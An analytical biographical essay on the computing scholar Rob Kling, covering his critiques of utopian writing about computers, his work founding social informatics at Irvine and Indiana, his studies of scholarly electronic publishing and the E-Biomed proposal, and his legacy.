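He was almost as critical of the pessimists. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had warned that news databases would destroy history, because people would come to accept as fact only what the databases contained. Kling thought this warning contained a useful caution, since a busy professional might well rely on a convenient database without noticing whose views it omitted. But Weizenbaum had not discussed the benefits of databases or when the harm might not occur. Historians, for instance, habitually check original sources.

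Abbe Mowshowitz, another critic of computing, predicted that office automation would bring factory discipline to clerical work and then erode the independence of professionals. Kling answered that professionals might use their influence to resist, and that some had already used computers to make their jobs more interesting.

Kling thought utopian and anti-utopian writing about computers made the same basic mistake of describing a possible future as if it were the only likely one. Utopian authors tended to leave out conflict, while anti-utopian authors made one side so powerful that resistance hardly mattered. Neither group wrote much about the ordinary situation in which people can do some things with a computer, get help with others and are confused by the rest.

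Kling preferred research based on observation to either genre, and he did not want writers to settle for a compromise between the two. "Life is more than a balance between romance and tragedy," he wrote. He still considered both genres legitimate ways to explore what was possible, and he admitted that close studies of computer use were usually too tied to the present to deal well with the distant future.

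The article is more convincing about individual authors than about the literature as a whole. Kling chose examples to illustrate the genres and did not count how common each genre was, so his judgment that utopian writing dominated rests on his own wide reading. An author's genre also does not determine whether a prediction is true. As Kling acknowledged, Douglas Engelbart's team at the Stanford Research Institute, inspired by an early vision of a desk-sized research machine, had built systems with a mouse and linked text years before these features reached the market. Utopian authors could predict future machines well and still misjudge how organizations would use them.

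Kling had applied the same reasoning to factories in a 1985 speech to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, quoted in part in the Los Angeles Times' *Rob Kling, 58; Specialist in Computers’ Societal Effect* (2003). He said that many people, especially white-collar workers, thought the best factory was one with almost nobody in it. In that view, people had no honorable role except to fill in where "the machines aren't good enough yet". He accepted that factories would automate, but wanted to know how they could still leave "a dignified place for people".

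He exaggerated when he claimed that nobody was asking this question. Scandinavian researchers and trade unions had been working together since the 1970s to give employees a say in the design of new technology. His claim was more accurate about American discussions of automation.

In 1992, Kling told the newspaper that computer technology had an "underside". Organizations often trained their employees badly, which made computers a source of stress. Communicating through computers could also deprive people of stimulating company, and personal data could become less private. King nevertheless describes him as "a technologist at heart" who believed that technology could do good.

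### Changing computer science from within

Kling thought computer scientists were too ready to believe extreme stories about computers, and he blamed their education. Students learned to solve technical problems, usually for an organization whose goals they took for granted. He also wanted them to learn to question those goals and to find out how a system would affect its users. According to Robbin and Day, he complained that computing education treated mathematics as the only legitimate kind of theory.

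Kling had first tried to change this in 1973, when he created a doctoral concentration at Irvine. It put the study of computer use inside a computer science department, where future computer scientists would encounter it. It also gave social researchers a place there. King, who had no training as a computer scientist, credits Kling for his own 20 years on a computer science faculty.

Many of Kling's colleagues considered his effort to persuade computer scientists to broaden their field hopeless. In Iacono and colleagues, King explains that computer science was still trying to establish itself as a science, and many in the field thought it should concentrate more narrowly on its technical core.

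From 1976 to 1984, Kling chaired a working group on the social accountability of computing for the International Federation for Information Processing, an association of computing societies. He was also a longtime member of the ACM's committee on computers and public policy. His 1980 paper on the social issues of computing was subtitled "From Arena to Discipline". Haigh sees the subtitle as a statement of Kling's aim to turn a set of public controversies into a subject with its own researchers, theories and courses. The federation gave Kling an award in 1983, and the ACM gave him one for service in 1984.

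*Computerization and Controversy*, a collection of readings for undergraduates, took the same approach to teaching. Kling edited the first edition with Charles Dunlop in 1991 and the second alone in 1996, adding a manual for instructors. Its subtitle, *Value Conflicts and Social Choices*, reflects his view that people had to choose among forms of computerization, and that their interests would often conflict. Kling (1996) introduced one section of the second edition with an article on productivity, competition between companies, bureaucracy and fights over power, topics a programming course would not normally cover.

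By 2003, these efforts had changed computer science less than Kling had hoped. Haigh judged that the social study of computing remained "marginal to the point of invisibility" in the American computer science curriculum. King was more positive and credited the Irvine School with helping to create a new class of academic programs, found at more than 40 major universities. The two judgments are compatible because those programs combined computing with fields such as communications and library science, giving Kling's subject more room outside traditional computer science than within it.

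### His record as a forecaster

Kling criticized other people's predictions for most of his career, but he also made his own. Three years after his death, Robbin and three others, all friends and colleagues who admired his work, wrote that many of his "zealous predictions about computerization failed". They do not specify which ones, so readers cannot tell how often he was wrong or whether the failures concerned the technology, its social effects or the speed of change.

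They suggest two reasons Kling went wrong. When they argued with him about the future, he would push an idea to its logical limit, sometimes to the point of absurdity. But he often reached that limit by extending present conditions in a straight line, whereas changes in computing can accelerate or build on one another. They also suspect he overcompensated for other scholars' belief that technology determines what happens to society.

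The calendar software shows how this kind of reasoning can mislead. Kling was right that Grudin had raised an important question in asking who would maintain the calendars. Neither said such software would never succeed, but a reader who assumed that the conditions of 1989 would last would probably have expected it to remain a burden for anyone without a secretary. Shared calendars became ordinary office software once most people had their own reasons to keep an electronic calendar and could update it easily.

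Predictions that the present will continue are sometimes right. In 1994, Kling expected utopian accounts to dominate popular and professional writing about computers for the rest of the decade. The enthusiasm of the internet boom fits that forecast well, but the forecast was fairly safe because he thought such accounts were already the most influential.

King, one of the four who acknowledged the failed predictions, had earlier been more optimistic about what the research could predict. In a work by Iacono and colleagues, he argued that a policy or a new system seldom produces one specific result. It changes the setting in which people act, and the results are hard to forecast because they develop from that change. A researcher who understands the setting may still predict with reasonable accuracy what will not happen. For example, someone who knows that welfare agencies value their independence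 can doubt that a shared database will unite them, even without knowing how they will use it.

This account of Kling's strengths is plausible, and the forecast that the Ada programming language would run into difficulties fits it. But many ambitious plans fall short, so predicting that one will is easier than predicting what will replace it. Someone who doubted every large computer project would also have been right about Ada. To show that Kling's research improved his forecasts, King would need a record of forecasts made in advance, including any in which Kling wrongly expected a system to disappoint.

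## Indiana University, The Information Society and the field after Kling's death, 1996–2026

### A library school recruits Kling

In August 1996, Kling left Irvine for Indiana University's School of Library and Information Science in Bloomington. The move was unusual for someone who had spent 23 years on a computer science faculty. Hackett (2003) recounts in *Managing Change* that the school had long focused on training librarians, who could once count on finding work because state law required every Indiana high school to have one.

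Blaise Cronin, the dean since 1991 according to Library Journal's *Indiana SLIS Dean Cronin Announces Resignation*, was trying to change that. Haigh writes that Cronin wanted to improve the school's research and add a program in information science, which studies how people organize, find and use information. Cronin later wrote that recruiting Kling had a "legitimating effect" on the discipline as well as on the school. He was praising his own appointment, but he also had some evidence of Kling's influence, because he and a colleague, Debora Shaw, had analyzed citations and concluded that Kling's work was influential in management, computer science, public administration and sociology.

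The obituaries explain more clearly why Indiana wanted Kling than why he wanted to leave Irvine. Lamb (2003), a former doctoral student, suggests a possible reason in *The Social Construction of Rob Kling*. She thought Kling felt dismissed by computer scientists, and that this drove him to seek allies in other disciplines.

At Indiana, Kling directed the master's program in information science and started the Center for Social Informatics, which held seminars, hosted visiting scholars and published working papers. He also worked with researchers at Indiana and elsewhere on a report, sponsored by the National Science Foundation (NSF), about what designers and managers of computer systems could learn from social informatics.

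### What social informatics claims

In *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change*, Kling (2000) defined social informatics as the interdisciplinary study of how people design and use information technologies, and of the consequences, taking into account "their interaction with institutional and cultural contexts". He credited the definition to a 1997 NSF-sponsored workshop, although Robbin and colleagues write that he had a "serviceable" version by 1996.

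Kling wanted a common name because the research was scattered among journals in computer science, communications, information systems and the social sciences, each with its own vocabulary. Even specialists had trouble finding important studies. He compared social informatics to gerontology, which has a shared subject but no single method.

The field's main claim is that a technology has no single effect on the people who use it. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers asked whether computers made work better or worse, and whether they centralized organizations. The answers varied from case to case. Clerks, for example, generally fared less well than professionals, who had more power over how their work changed. Kling therefore wanted researchers to ask for whom a system was useful, and under what conditions.

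His main example came from Wanda Orlikowski's study of a consulting firm with the pseudonym Alpha Consulting. In 1989, Alpha bought 10,000 copies of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages and documents, so that consultants in different cities could learn from one another's projects. The firm's director of information technology thought the program's value was obvious. He gave the staff no examples of how to use it, because he feared examples would limit their imagination.

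Junior consultants, who were supposed to be among the main users, hardly used Notes. Alpha promoted or dismissed them every two years and expected them to bill nearly all their time to clients. Learning to use Notes took 20 to 30 hours, but the firm gave them no account to charge those hours to. At $150 an hour, a consultant would have had to persuade a client to pay $3,000 to $4,500 for the training. Partners, whose jobs were secure, used Notes a little more. Tax specialists in Washington used it heavily. They had fixed salaries, and sending advice to other offices helped them show they were worth their cost.

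Ernst & Young, another consulting firm, organized its use of Notes differently. By 1997 it had 22 networks of consultants with shared expertise. Each network had a half-time editor who recorded lessons from projects, prompted colleagues to contribute and removed material that was no longer useful.

The differences within Alpha are good evidence that incentives matter, since every group had the same program and the same employer. The comparison between the two firms is weaker evidence. Ernst & Young's consultants used Notes several years later, when office workers had more experience with such programs, and the firm's editors made its databases more useful regardless of the consultants' incentives.

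Kling applied similar reasoning to home use of the internet. He distinguished technological access, meaning suitable equipment, from social access, which included the skills and support people needed to use it. In HomeNet, a Carnegie Mellon University study of ordinary households, more than 70 percent called the help desk. Participants' initial computer skills still limited their internet use after a year online. Kling concluded that programs for poorer schools and rural adults should provide help as well as machines.

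He doubted that falling prices would solve the problem. Computers had become much cheaper, yet the gap in access between the richest and poorest American households grew by 29 percent between 1997 and 1998. This is weaker evidence than HomeNet, because richer households usually buy new products first, so the gap can widen for a while before others catch up.

### Whether Kling founded the field

Indiana University's notice of Kling's death refers to "the field Rob named social informatics", and Kling himself wrote in 2000 of "coining a new term". But Robbin and colleagues report that he learned the term from European colleagues in the early 1980s and adopted it as a workable label for existing research.

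Their account is more convincing because it explains where he found the term, and because one of the four, Jacques Berleur, worked in Belgium and had no obvious reason to repeat an Indiana story. The name also has a longer history outside the United States. A. V. Sokolov and his colleagues in the Soviet Union were developing their own version of social informatics in the 1970s, and researchers in Norway and Slovenia began working under that name in the 1980s.

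Kling can reasonably be called the founder of social informatics as an organized field in North America. Others were studying the social effects of computers before him, but from the mid-1990s he promoted the name, gave researchers a definition they could share, and built a center where students could learn the subject.

### Journals as socio-technical interaction networks

Much of Kling's research at Indiana concerned electronic publishing by scientists. In his 2000 introduction, he compared two online journals that both started in 1997 and had working software.

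*Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* posted each submitted article for three months of signed public discussion, then sent it to confidential reviewers. Its board included senior European researchers, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences printed an annual edition. Zoltan Nadasdy of Rutgers University designed *The Electronic Journal of Cognitive and Brain Sciences* to run automatically, without editors. Anonymous readers rated each article, and the software accepted those with a high enough average rating.

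By the end of 1999, the AI journal had accepted 58 articles. Nadasdy's had accepted none and had six under review. Nadasdy had invited about 100 senior scientists to contribute, but none submitted an article. Kling thought the AI journal did better because it offered authors an audience of researchers they knew, while Nadasdy's offered only votes from strangers.

This is plausible, but the journals also served different disciplines, and AI researchers were already used to sharing unpublished work. Another complication, from Kling's own notes, is that *The Chicago Journal of Theoretical Computer Science* had an editorial board of 41 people but published only four to six articles a year.

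Kling called the arrangement behind a journal a socio-technical interaction network. It includes the software, authors, editors, reviewers and readers, and the relationships among them. It can also include people who never open the journal, such as members of a promotion committee, because a young researcher may avoid an online journal that the committee might not respect.

The idea developed from the web of computing, which gave researchers little guidance on what to leave out. *Scientific Collaboratories as Socio-Technical Interaction Networks*, a paper by Kling, McKim and colleagues about laboratories that scientists can use remotely, proposed a way to decide what to include. It started with two kinds of relationship. In a resource dependency, one participant needs something from another, such as money, equipment or a favorable review. In account-taking, people adjust their behavior to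 someone else's likely reaction, as when a scientist chooses a problem with a rival laboratory in mind.

Kling and his coauthors also borrowed from actor-network theory, which explains how scientists and engineers win support for a claim or a technology by enlisting both people and equipment. Kling's group thought the theory worked better for the development of new systems than for their everyday use.

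They illustrated their own approach with a university that wants to build a community among graduate students in different departments. An email list would reach students easily, but its messages would compete with more urgent ones. A web discussion board would keep the conversation separate, but students who found it empty would be slower to return, which would keep it empty. Both would also leave a written record, a drawback because students often want to talk about their professors. A regular lunch might therefore work better than either, even though it uses less technology.

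The two kinds of relationship make the analysis more manageable, because a researcher can ask people whom they depend on and whose opinions they consider. But a scientist may take account of dozens of people, and the researcher still has to judge which of them matter.

### Why physicists shared drafts and biologists did not

Since 1991, physicists had been posting papers, most of them before peer review, on an online archive created by the physicist Paul Ginsparg. In 1999, Ginsparg predicted that biologists would move to a unified archive of some kind within 10 to 20 years, because it was the best way to communicate knowledge. Kling and McKim (2000) disagreed in *Not Just a Matter of Time*.

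They pointed out that online publishing costs about the same in every field, so cost alone could not explain why some fields had adopted it in such different forms. They thought trust mattered more. Scientists must trust an unreviewed paper enough to spend time reading it, and authors must trust that sharing a draft will not help a competitor overtake them.

High-energy physics met both conditions unusually well. A large experiment could involve more than 400 people, dozens of whom might review a paper before its release. Other physicists usually knew about the experiment long before the results appeared, which made it hard for anyone to steal the credit. Physicists had also exchanged drafts on paper for decades, so posting them to the online archive continued an old practice.

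Molecular biologists normally shared drafts only with close colleagues, though they were not opposed to sharing material online. Many of their journals required authors to put gene sequences in public databases before publication. Scientific societies also had different rules. In 1996, the American Psychological Association told authors not to post manuscripts on the internet at any stage, while the Association for Computing Machinery allowed them to post drafts on their own servers.

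Kling and McKim suggested four features of a field that might explain such differences: the cost of its projects, how much researchers know about one another's current work, its ties to industry, and whether a few journals publish most of the important results. They drew these from earlier research, including interviews in about ten disciplines, and were still testing them in a larger study.

### E-Biomed becomes PubMed Central

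An attempt to bring the physicists' system to medicine was already under way. At a December 1998 meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Ginsparg persuaded the geneticist Pat Brown and David Lipman, an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), to use his archive as their model. Harold Varmus, the NIH director, took up their plan and published it as E-Biomed on May 5, 1999. The service would be free to readers and have two parts, one for articles approved by editorial boards and one for papers that authors posted themselves after a basic screening but no peer review.

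On August 30, NIH (1999) announced PubMed Central instead and invited publishers, societies and editorial boards to supply its content. Authors could no longer post papers directly, and publishers could wait up to a year before making an article available.

In *The Remarkable Transformation of E-Biomed into PubMed Central*, Kling, Fortuna and King (2001) examined 269 messages that Varmus had received and posted on a public forum. (This King was Adam King of Indiana, not Kling's Irvine colleague John King.) Of the 224 people who wrote, about 125 supported E-Biomed and 60 opposed it. Only nine were officials of scientific societies, nearly all of them opposed, but the new plan met many of the societies' objections.

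Kling and colleagues gave several reasons for the societies' influence. Society officials claimed to speak for thousands of members. They also lobbied Congress for NIH's budget, and one society reminded Varmus of this in its comments. NIH needed the cooperation of journals, which owned the copyright in published articles and often refused papers that had already appeared online. Finally, society officials and publishers met Varmus in person, while most individual scientists had only the forum. Poynder (2012), writing later and from outside Kling's group, also attributes the change to protests from publishers.

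Kling and his coauthors concluded that "stakeholder politics and personal interests reign supreme" in policy debates. Their evidence suggests that politics mattered but does not show that it outweighed everything else. They had no full record of the private meetings, and some opponents had a serious concern that patients might be harmed if doctors acted on unreviewed research. The forum was also a poor guide to scientists' opinions in general, since it included only people who felt strongly enough to write.

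Kling and McKim cited the episode as evidence that biology would not simply copy physics, but it does not fit well with their explanation of why biologists did not share drafts. If most individual scientists welcomed E-Biomed, as the forum suggested, the obstacle may have been the societies and publishers more than distrust among biologists. *The real stakes of virtual publishing* (Kling, Spector and Fortuna, 2004), a journal version of the study, appeared after Kling's death.

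Kling and McKim had expected the divide between fields to change "slowly, if at all" over about 20 years. In 2013, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory opened bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review, and large numbers of them came to use it. Kling and McKim were right that change would be slow and that peer-reviewed journals would survive, but Ginsparg was right that more fields would move toward posting papers before review.

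### Editing The Information Society

Lamb recalls that delays, biases and rigid formats at leading journals often frustrated Kling as an author, and that he brought this experience to *The Information Society* when he became its editor-in-chief in 1995.

Harmeet Sawhney, a telecommunications professor at Indiana who worked with Kling for three years, thought Kling had guided the journal more by attitude than by a plan. In *Update on journal The Information Society (TIS)*, Sawhney (2003) wrote that Kling had "no methodological fetish" and welcomed work from any perspective if it opened "a window in the mind". As a result, the journal printed papers from very different research traditions side by side. Sawhney was giving his impression three weeks after Kling's death, and he did not compare the journal's contents with those of earlier years.

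Kling also used the journal to promote social informatics, and published his introduction to the field there in 2000. After he died, Sawhney became interim editor and promised to preserve Kling's approach.

### Death, unfinished work and honors

Kling died suddenly of cardiovascular disease on May 15, 2003, at 58. He left an outline for a book provisionally titled *Computerization Within Societies: A Social Informatics Perspective*. Robbin and colleagues write that he planned to bring together the field's main ideas and illustrate them vividly enough for readers to use in their own lives and research. Early chapters would examine how people talked about technology and social change. Later ones would cover workplaces, internet companies, scholarly publishing and distance education, followed by a critical discussion of "information societies".

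Information Today's *New book offers a framework for studying and teaching the human contexts* (2005) announced the publication of a different book, *Understanding and Communicating Social Informatics*, by Kling, Howard Rosenbaum and Steve Sawyer. The book explained the field's research and discussed how to teach it and present it to professionals.

Besides his awards from computing societies in the 1980s, Kling had received an honorary doctorate in social sciences from the Free University of Brussels in 1987. Lamb remembers that he was particularly proud of it. *PostSuburban California*, a book about the development of Orange County that he edited with two colleagues, won a history prize in 1992. The American Association for the Advancement of Science elected him a fellow in 2001.

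Kling's widow, Mitzi Lewison, established a $10,000 scholarship in social informatics, which Rosenbaum announced in *Information about Rob Kling Social Informatics Scholarship fund*, and the school provided matching funds. In 2004, Indiana renamed the center after him. The International Federation for Information Processing dedicated a 2006 conference volume, *Social Informatics: An Information Society for All?*, to his memory. The center's *About Rob Kling* also lists a tribute in *The Information Society*. In 2007, the journal reprinted a 1999 article by Kling that was an earlier version of his introduction to the field.

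### The center and Kling's ideas since 2003

Kling's death interrupted the center's work and left the future of social informatics at Indiana uncertain. According to the history published by the Rob Kling Center for Social Informatics, several faculty members, including some he had mentored, continued the teaching and research and attracted new students.

In his last interview, days before he died, Kling criticized the way Indiana set up a separate School of Informatics in 2000. He told Hackett that the university had ignored obvious overlaps with the library school and confused students. He wanted the faculty to work out which programs crossed between the schools and to advertise related courses together. The university has since gone further by making information and library science a department of the Luddy School of Informatics, Computing, and Engineering.

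In 2026, the Rob Kling Center for Social Informatics supports a speaker series, a minor for doctoral students, research by faculty fellows, and a doctoral fellowship in Kling's name. Its home page lists Noriko Hara as director. Another page on the site still lists Pnina Fichman, but the home page has a 2026 copyright date and is probably more current.

Kling was the main advocate of socio-technical interaction networks, but researchers elsewhere have continued to test and develop the approach since his death. Researchers also still use his work on computerization movements, as Han, Gstrein and colleagues did in their study of AI adoption.
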